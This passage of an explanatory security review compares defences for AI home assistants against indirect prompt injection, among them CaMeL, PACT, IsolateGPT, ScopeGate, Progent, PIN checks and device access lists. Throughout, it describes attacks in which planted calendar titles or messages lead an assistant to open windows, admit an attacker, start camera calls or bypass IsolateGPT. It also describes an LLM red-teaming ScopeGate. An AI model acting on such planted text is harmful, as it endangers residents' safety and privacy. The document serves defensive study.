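CaMeL is as secure on the ordinary, single-agent AgentDojo as its design suggests, but estimates of how much it reduces the agent's usefulness differ. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the reduction in the original evaluation as comparatively modest. Developers of rival defences later reported less favourable results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, in an adapted run of the released code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack and 195 of 629 with one. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their system completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks on three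 strong models, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL, which puts CaMeL somewhere between 22% and 38%.

Two separate teams arrived at roughly 30%, which is hard to dismiss even though competitors have little incentive to tune someone else's system. The tool descriptions may partly explain the figure. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs the output's exact structure, which AgentDojo's descriptions don't provide. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to get reasonable results, and they note that CaMeL's developers had done the same.

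The drop in task success also depends on the model. On a second benchmark, in which an orchestrator and four other agents deal with industrial equipment, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points over the five models and 0.85 points for the two strongest. If the loss keeps shrinking as models get stronger, it may become tolerable without any change to the design.

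Some of these failures will remain, because most came from committing to a program before seeing the data. An ordinary assistant that finds a meeting has moved to another building can look up the new route, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner anticipated the move. A request like "Get the house ready for whatever is on tomorrow" can hardly be planned without reading the calendar. The researchers also saw agents fetch data for a slightly different machine or period from the one requested, and the program continued anyway. At home, this could mean heating the house according to the wrong day's meetings.

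CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the time spent writing the program, correcting it after errors and calling the reader. A user may accept the delay when booking a trip, but probably not when asking the assistant to turn on the kitchen lights.

### The right plan with the wrong person in it

Ji and colleagues' example shows a different limit. A homeowner's assistant took a planted ID from a message and admitted an attacker instead of the homeowner's daughter. The planner's program was correct, and the assistant made exactly the calls the homeowner had asked for, in the right order.

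This is argument substitution, in which the attacker changes a tool's arguments but not the choice of tool. A fixed plan can't prevent it, because the user asked for a value that only the message could supply.

CaMeL's policies are meant for this kind of case, but Ji and colleagues mention none in their account of the test, so they may have tested only the plan. If so, the result is a reason not to rely on the plan alone, but it doesn't show that CaMeL with a suitable policy would have opened the door.

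*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's design in a small formal language and follows an email address that the reader extracts from an untrusted message. The address keeps its untrusted label after extraction, so a policy can check for that label. A policy on the front door could likewise refuse any ID with an untrusted label.

But the daughter's real ID came from the same message and has the same label. The policy would keep the attacker out and the daughter too. The developer could do better in several ways, each with its own weakness:

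- The messaging tool could record who sent each message, and the policy could accept an ID only from the daughter's account. This fails if she forwards or quotes someone else's text.
- The assistant could ask the owner to confirm. The owner probably doesn't know the daughter's ID by heart, so the question would have to show the name registered to that ID in the household's own records.
- The policy could accept only IDs that the owner had entered earlier. This is the safest, but the owner then has no need to look in the message.

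Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, makes the first two ideas more systematic by giving each argument a role. In their example, a user asks an agent to email the boss a summary of a web page. The page may supply the body of the email, because the task requires it, but not the recipient. A rule that treats the email as a single action has to allow both or block both. PACT would class the ID in the door example as a target, like the recipient, and block it if it came from a message.

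PACT's weak point is identifying roles and origins. With perfect information about where each value came from, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack in the researchers' diagnostic tests. When it had to infer roles and origins automatically for 20 real MCP tools, it got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins right. A household could label the roles for a dozen devices by hand, but PACT would still have to infer the origins.

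CaMeL's records also have gaps. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter can miss an influence that works through a condition. Suppose a program sets the room to "bedroom" and changes it to "kitchen" if an event title mentions dinner. If no title does, the room stays "bedroom" and is still labelled as trusted, even though whoever wrote the titles determined which room was chosen. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, which is in CaMeL's current code and seems fixable.

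Timing is a further difficulty when the tools are physical. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the call, by which time earlier steps have already run. An assistant might switch off the alarm and then find that it isn't allowed to open the door. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it starts, by converting it into a diagram of possible steps and testing every path. One of their rules for office security could be adapted to a home as follows:

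$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{device\_from\_reader} \Rightarrow \mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{open\_window}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{confirm}]\big)$$

In words, if the reader supplied the device name, no path through the program may open a window before the user confirms. A program that breaks the rule never starts, and the planner can try again with an explanation of what was wrong. By design, the method overestimates what loops might do, so it will reject some safe programs.

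### Separate rooms for separate tools

IsolateGPT has a similar aim but relies more on models. A central model, the Hub, plans the task and hands each part to a Spoke, a separate model in charge of one tool. If a Spoke tries to use a tool that isn't in the Hub's plan, IsolateGPT treats this as a possible attack. If a user asked "What are my next events?", the plan would include only the calendar, so IsolateGPT would catch a calendar Spoke that tried to open a window.

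Ji and colleagues found two ways past IsolateGPT, both using text planted in a database the assistant consulted. In the first, the text reached the Hub, where nothing separated it from the planning, and the front door opened. The second used the anonymous Spoke that the Hub starts for the intermediate work in a plan with several steps. IsolateGPT didn't properly check what that Spoke was allowed to do, so when planted text from the first step reached it, the Spoke opened the door without raising an alarm.

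Attacks meant to cause financial harm succeeded 51.06% of the time when the text reached the Hub, about as often as against an agent with no defence (49.67%). When the text reached only a Spoke, 3.27% succeeded. Separation therefore helps, but much depends on keeping such text out of the planner's context.

This matters for delayed triggering because the Hub has a memory. If that memory contains the week's event titles when the user says "thanks", the stranger's text is where it can do the most harm. Ji and colleagues didn't test that sequence, but their database attack is similar, since they describe an agent's memory as a specialised database of the same kind.

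### Checking the call itself

ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic built after finding that popular frameworks don't check argument values, makes no attempt to protect the planner. It assumes that an attacker may already control the model, and asks only whether the proposed call is acceptable. No language model takes part in the decision. The check has five stages:

1. **Scope.** The tool must be on the operator's list.
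2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have an approved value, such as an account that belongs to the merchant.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a real number between zero and a limit.
4. **Idempotency.** If the tool has side effects and the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key, which helps to stop a repeated request from taking effect twice.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses anything that hasn't passed every stage, including any call that causes an error in the check.

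The list of approved values must never come from a model, directly or indirectly, because the planted text that changes the account in the call could also add that account to the list. Mellafe Zuvic applies this rule both to policies written in advance and to those loaded during a conversation. The rule is easy to break by accident. A homeowner who tells the assistant "let Anna open the front door from now on" is asking a model to edit the policy. A developer who followed the rule would have to send the homeowner to a settings page.

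In the tests, ScopeGate refused the same payout to an attacker's account that LangChain had made by default. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to evade the check with tricks such as altered spellings, invisible characters and odd data types. These attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, where the value "not a number" passed the money check because testing whether it exceeded the limit returned false.

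Mellafe Zuvic then let a language model, GLM-5.2, attack the system for 40 rounds and told it why each attempt had failed. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test.

These are small numbers. If the ten legitimate calls were a random sample of what users ask for, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as

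$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

with 95% confidence. The 48 and 29 are harder to interpret in this way. A fixed check gives the same answer to the same call every time, so what matters is whether some kind of call is missing from the list, and one person wrote both the list and the defence. Mellafe Zuvic says as much, and calls for broader testing by others.

Even so, a short fixed program will probably hold up better than a detector, because clever wording can't make two different account numbers match. There is still little direct evidence for this. Narisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested defences of this type against attackers who adapt, and concluded that their result was consistent with the hypothesis but did not establish it.

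### Permissions for one task at a time

ScopeGate's policy stays the same for the whole conversation, so an assistant that is allowed to open windows at all can also open them when the user says "thanks". Applying least privilege to each task would prevent this.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write rules for an agent's privileges, and these rules can cover a tool's arguments as well as the tool itself. MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for authorising tool calls according to least privilege. Mellafe Zuvic describes it as closely related to ScopeGate.

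The adapted runs in *SecureClaw* allow a rough comparison of Progent with CaMeL. Progent's figures are calculated from the differences the paper reports between Progent and its own system.

| AgentDojo | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0 of 629 | At least 20 of 629 |
| Tasks completed under attack | 195 of 629 | 337 of 629 |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 |

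Progent completed about twice as many ordinary tasks but let at least 3% of attacks through. Many people would accept that tradeoff for an assistant that reads out a calendar. It is less attractive for an assistant that controls a front door, though none of these tasks involved one.

Ji and colleagues mainly criticize Progent and similar systems for often looking at single exchanges between an agent and a tool. A rule that checks one exchange at a time may detect a valid request to the home agent but not that a calendar title prompted it two messages earlier.

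Someone also has to decide which permissions each task needs, and homeowners are not going to write a new policy for every request. A model could derive the permissions from the request, but Mellafe Zuvic considers it circular for a model to set its own limits. That objection is convincing if the model has already read outside text, but weaker if a separate model sees only the user's words, as CaMeL's planner does, because a planted event title can't reach it. The separate model could still misunderstand the request, or it could have been tampered with during training, a threat ScopeGate is also meant to withstand. A sensible compromise might be to let the model reduce the permissions for a task but never extend them beyond a list the owner has set by hand.

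### Why a window is harder than a bank account

ScopeGate can detect a fraudulent payment by its account number, but a command to open the living-room window looks the same whether it comes from the user or an attacker.

How much a check on values can do for a home depends on the device:

| Call | What a value check can test | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Change a payout account | Whether the account is on the list | A change to another listed account |
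| Give someone front-door access | Whether the ID belongs to the household | Access for a listed person nobody meant to admit |
| Switch on the boiler | Temperature and running time | Unwanted heating within the limits |
| Join a video call | Whether the meeting is on an approved list | A meeting the user approved without knowing who sent it |
| Open a window | Which window, and perhaps how far | Any command for a permitted window |

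The check is useful for the door and the boiler. It would have stopped the attacker in the daughter example, and a two-hour limit would prevent the boiler from running for a week in an empty house. It could also keep the ground-floor windows off the list. For any window that stays on the list, the values can't show whether the resident wants it open, so the check needs other information.

The check has to trace the decision to call the tool as well as the origin of the arguments. Fan and colleagues state that PACT doesn't cover attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted constants. "Open" and "living room" are such constants, since they could come from the home's own list of devices. FIDES traces the decision by labeling the choice of tool, and CaMeL does it by having the planner make the choice before any outside text arrives.

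ScopeGate's fourth stage already requires a key from outside the model, though only to limit repeated calls. A developer could also require a key to prove that the user recently requested the action. Pressing "open" in an app, or saying it, would create a key that works once, for one device, within the next minute, but saying "thanks" would not. Less direct requests are harder to handle. If the user says "it's stuffy in here", a component without access to the calendar should decide whether that justifies a key for the window. Scheduled actions need separate treatment because the request may be hours old by the time the window opens.

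**Time and presence.** The owner could allow windows to open only during the day, or only when somebody is at home. The time and occupancy readings would have to come from a clock and sensors that the model can't write to. The rule would help against a burglar who wants an empty house, but much less against someone who wants to photograph the resident, who has to be there for the attack to work. It could also fail to stop the calendar attack, which opens the window when the user talks to the assistant about the day's meetings. Many people will do that at home in the morning, when every condition is satisfied.

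## What can the device or the meeting app refuse?

A check like ScopeGate, which sits between the model and its tools, is the last one the assistant's developer controls. The command then goes to software run by the window's manufacturer, or the link goes to Zoom, and either company can add its own checks. A planted title that manipulates the orchestrator does not directly affect the manufacturer's software, so that software can still refuse the command even when every earlier defence has failed. Researchers were studying what smart-home platforms should refuse well before anyone connected a language model to a home.

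### Apps that got the whole lock

*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined SmartThings, a Samsung-owned platform that then offered 521 apps. Each app requested bundles of commands, such as "lock" or "battery", and the user chose which devices the app could use them on.

The researchers analysed the source code of 499 SmartThings apps and found two design flaws. First, SmartThings granted commands in bundles that were too coarse, so an app that only ever locked the door could also unlock it. This gave at least 276 apps (55%) commands they didn't use. Second, SmartThings gave an app access to everything a chosen device could do, even if the app had asked for only one bundle. This affected 213 apps (43%).

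The second flaw let the researchers build a battery monitor that read a door lock's entry codes as the owner created them and sent them out by text message. They also planted a new code in a lock, switched off a holiday mode that made an empty house look occupied, and set off a false carbon monoxide alarm. When they described the battery monitor to 22 SmartThings users, 20 wanted it to monitor the door lock, and only three realised it could send out the codes. The sample is small, but the users were home-automation enthusiasts, who might be expected to understand the risk better than most people.

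SmartThings told the researchers that it would strengthen the access tokens involved in planting the code. SmartThings also played down the risk, according to SecurityWeek. Samsung has since replaced the system those apps ran on, so the percentages apply only to the old system.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest grouping device commands by risk instead of by function, and this advice is still relevant. Turning an oven on at the wrong moment could start a fire, while turning it off may only leave dinner uncooked. With commands grouped by risk, someone could let an assistant close the windows when it rains without also letting it open them.

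### Rules that outsiders could trigger

The other early study examined IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that lets people connect devices and online accounts with simple rules. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) applied Biba's idea to 19,323 published rules. They labelled each trigger by who could cause it and each action by who should be able to cause it. A rule violated integrity if a less trusted trigger controlled a more trusted action.

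About half the rules (49.9%) broke the secrecy or integrity policy, and 33.2% broke the integrity policy, counting those that also broke the secrecy policy. One rule that broke the integrity policy toggled a smart switch whenever anyone posted an Instagram photo from a certain area. Another opened a window when the house got too hot. The researchers point out that a burglar could trigger it by switching off the air conditioning at an outside fuse box, without access to the window or any account.

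A violation of this kind often does no harm. *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed. Automated analysis flagged about 57% of them, but when the researchers considered what each rule did and in what setting, only 8.6% posed a serious integrity risk. The most common integrity violation involved sources such as newspaper sites, which few people could manipulate. Blocking every flagged flow would mostly have stopped automations people wanted, which is also the main worry about applying SEAgent's rule to a home.

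IFTTT has grown from 364 connected services in October 2016 to over 1,000 by its own count. The more important change is that an assistant can act without a rule set up by the user. An IFTTT user chooses both the trigger and the action, so an outsider can only set off something the user has already connected, and the user can look through the list and delete risky rules. If Gemini can read mail, calendar events and notifications, and can operate ten devices, then 30 combinations of source and device are available at once, without the owner having written a rule for any of them.

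### A PIN for the window

Google's answer for sensitive devices is a second check that the device maker carries out. As Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes it, a request to open a protected window would go like this:

1. Google Assistant sends the maker's service the device, the command and its settings.
2. The service returns an error, which means that it needs a PIN.
3. The Assistant asks the user for the PIN, aloud or on the screen.
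4. The Assistant sends the request again with the PIN attached.
5. The service checks the PIN, and opens the window only if it is right.

A stranger's event title can make the orchestrator issue the command, but it can't supply a PIN the stranger doesn't know. With a four-digit PIN and a limit of five attempts, guessing would succeed one time in 2,000. Google provides an error message that directs the user to the device's own app after too many failed attempts.

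The table gives the checks that Google requires before it certifies a maker's connection to its platform.

| Action | Required check |
|---|---|
| Unlock a door | PIN |
| Lock a door | None |
| Open or close a door, garage, gate or window | PIN |
| Switch a camera on or off | PIN |
| Disarm an alarm | PIN |
| Restart or update a router | PIN |
| Set an air conditioner's temperature, in Japan | Yes or no |
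| Switch on a light or a boiler, or raise a blind | None |

Google has applied the lesson from the oven to locks, which need a PIN only for the dangerous action, unlocking. It has not applied it to windows, which need a PIN to close as well as to open.

Windows are on this list, yet Nassi and colleagues opened one with a "thanks". They don't describe how the window was connected, so several explanations are possible. Google may have added windows to the list after the tests. In 2021, Chrome Unboxed described the requirement only generally, as covering devices that unlock doors or affect privacy and safety. The rule also depends on the device type that the maker declares, so a window motor connected as a blind or an ordinary switch would need no PIN. A homemade connection that never went through certification wouldn't need one either.

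Gemini also has its own restrictions, which differ from the list for device makers. Those Google announced at launch did not cover windows, and 9to5Google listed window shades among the devices Gemini could operate. When a user asked why Gemini wouldn't open a garage door from a watch, moralesvicente, a specialist on Google's Nest forum, replied that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security. One suggested alternative was to open the door manually in the Google Home app.

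Sending the user to another app is less convenient than asking for a PIN but probably safer, because the user has to find the door in that app and press the button, which text in Gemini's context can't do. If the user types a PIN into the chat, it may stay in the model's context, where a planted title could cause the model to reuse it. Google's guide for device makers doesn't specify which component handles the digits. Ordinary code should collect them and keep them away from the model.

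The yes-or-no check is even weaker. The second request carries only the value "true", so the maker's service cannot distinguish a deliberate yes from a "sure" that the user meant for something else. Google advises against using this check for security devices.

Amazon's Alexa similarly requires a spoken code before it unlocks a door, and the owner must first enable voice unlocking.

### Blinds and boilers

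Locks therefore get the most protection, windows are nominally protected, and blinds and boilers usually have no protection. Leaving the boiler unprotected is defensible because the harm is wasted money, and requiring a PIN every time someone turned on the heating would annoy people far more often than it stopped an attacker.

The risk from blinds is harder to dismiss. The open window is rated critical because it gives a view into the home, and raising ground-floor blinds at night would give the same view.

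Device makers can go beyond Google's minimum by requiring a PIN for any device, and they can decide case by case when to ask for it. In Google's example, a door requires a PIN only if the owner's electronic key fob isn't nearby. A maker of blinds could require one after dark but not in the morning. Some products also let the owner choose. Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* explains how users of its home hub can set a four-digit code and pick the devices it protects. This helps people who have thought about the risk, but a SmartThings user who gave a battery monitor access to the front door would probably not have chosen to protect the blinds.

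Google tells users that Gemini's home controls are "for convenience only" and that they shouldn't rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop could cause injury. This is reasonable advice about commands that fail, but it doesn't help when a command works and nobody in the house wanted it.

### Access lists on the device

Matter, a smart-home standard backed by Google, Amazon, Apple and others, puts an access list on the device itself. Each entry gives a controller, such as a hub, a level of access. The main levels are View (reading the device's state), Operate (sending ordinary commands), Manage (changing settings) and Administer (editing the access list).

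If the assistant had its own entry with only View access to a window, it could report that the window was open but couldn't open it. The assistant can't bypass this form of capability gating because the device enforces it.

Matter's access levels are poorly suited to stopping the calendar attack. The Operate level covers both raising and lowering a blind, so the access control list can't allow only the safe direction. Each entry also identifies a controller, and in a typical home the owner's phone app and the assistant both work through the same hub, so restricting that hub would disable the app's button too. Matter locks can require a PIN for remote commands, but Matter's ordinary commands for blinds have no field for one.

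### Whose words were they?

All these checks would be easier to design if the window's software received information about what prompted the command. In Google's sample requests, the maker's service receives a request number, the device, the command and, where needed, the PIN. Nothing in them distinguishes a user who has just said "open the window" from one who said "thanks" while a stranger's event title was in the assistant's context. Matter's access list identifies the controller but not what prompted the command. No consumer smart-home interface seems to pass on where the words behind a command came from.

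SmartThings had a simpler version of this problem. Its apps couldn't verify who had raised an event, so a false carbon monoxide reading set off the siren. Fernandes and colleagues recommended giving every app a strong identity, and noted that Android already lets an app check which other app sent it a message. This wouldn't be enough in the calendar case, because the command really does come from the owner's assistant and would pass even a perfect identity check.

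A later design by Fernandes and others, which Cobb and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work, comes closer. In it, an IFTTT-like platform gets a separate access token for each rule, instead of one token for everything in an account. A token for "close the blinds at sunset" could not then be used to open the window. A household could use this design for regular routines that follow fixed rules, but people talk to an assistant so that they don't have to write a rule first.

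An assistant could instead send one extra bit with each command, set to 1 if text from outside the household might have influenced the decision. The window's service could then demand a PIN only when the bit was 1, and the maker would learn nothing about what the text said. Ordinary code that tracks labels, as FIDES does, would have to set the bit, because an attacker could have fooled the model. Once the assistant had read the calendar, the bit would stay at 1 for the rest of the conversation, but the user would need a PIN only for the window, not for the kitchen lights.

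### From a Zoom link to a live camera

The video call passes through three more pieces of software after Gemini decides to open the link, and each of them could interrupt it.

On Android, an app's developer can register the web addresses that belong to the app, and a link to one of them then opens the app directly, usually without asking the user. Recent versions of Android restrict background apps from opening new screens, but this helps little here because the user is talking to Gemini at the time. The phone's owner can turn off link opening for Zoom in the settings. Meeting links then open in the browser, where joining normally takes another tap.

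The next check is the camera permission, which Android asks the user to grant when an app first needs the camera. Somebody who uses Zoom regularly has probably chosen to allow it while the app is in use, which includes when a link has just opened the app. Choosing "only this time" makes Android ask again in later sessions, but few people who have daily meetings would put up with that. Since 2021, Android has also shown a green mark while the camera is on, though this only tells the user that filming has started. A switch introduced at the same time blocks the camera for every app, so it prevents filming if the user has turned it on beforehand.

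Zoom is the last place where the attack can be stopped. One setting shows users their own picture and requires a tap before they join with video, and another keeps the camera off when they join. Either should stop the attack as Nassi and colleagues describe it. Zoom's waiting room wouldn't, because the host, who is the attacker here, decides who comes in.

The preview is probably the best of these controls. Zoom's code draws it, so the planted title can't change what it shows, and a person who sees their own face after thanking an assistant has good reason to be suspicious. It adds one tap per meeting. Nassi and colleagues report that Zoom started automatically and streamed the user, so presumably no preview delayed it on their phone.

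The tap in the browser and the tap on the preview are safeguards only if a person does the tapping. Google now lets Gemini operate some Android apps itself. An agent that could operate Zoom this way might press "join", so apps with access to a camera will need a button that only a human can press.

The attacks that used a web browser are harder to refuse. By the time a page has loaded, the attacker's server has already received the phone's IP address and any event titles in the web address.

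### Countdown, notification and undo

Some commands will get past every check. For these, Nassi and colleagues recommend telling the user what the assistant has done, in addition to the countdown and undo button they propose.

A countdown suits the window attack because the action follows the user's "thanks", when the user is talking to the assistant and has a fair chance of hearing "opening the window in ten seconds". It would help much less if planted text had scheduled the task for three in the morning. The device could also give the warning itself. Many motorised garage doors already beep and flash before they close unattended, to protect anyone underneath, and a window could do the same before it opened. The resident would hear it even with the phone in another room, but nobody would hear it if the house were empty, as a burglar would prefer.

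**Notifications** limit damage that builds up over time. If a 3-kilowatt electric boiler ran continuously for a week, it would use

$$3\ \text{kW} \times 168\ \text{h} = 504\ \text{kWh}$$

A thermostat would keep the real figure well below that. If the owner saw a message and switched the boiler off after ten minutes, the boiler would have used half a kilowatt-hour. Like a confirmation prompt, the message has to come from ordinary code and appear outside the chat.

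Undoing an action can return a device to its earlier state, but it can't erase what happened in the meantime. This is why opening the window and starting the video call can be easy to reverse and still rate as critical for privacy.

| Action | What undo can restore | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | The light goes off | Almost nothing |
| Boiler on | The boiler goes off | The cost of the energy used |
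| Event deleted | The event returns to the calendar | A missed appointment, if nobody noticed in time |
| Window opened | The window closes | Stolen property, an intruder or photographs |
| Video call started | The call ends | Whatever the attacker saw or recorded |
| Event titles sent out | Nothing | The attacker's copy |

Being able to undo an action is therefore a good reason to let an assistant switch lights without asking, but not to let it open windows or start calls without asking. If the device or meeting app is going to refuse those actions, it has to do so before the motor runs or the camera starts.
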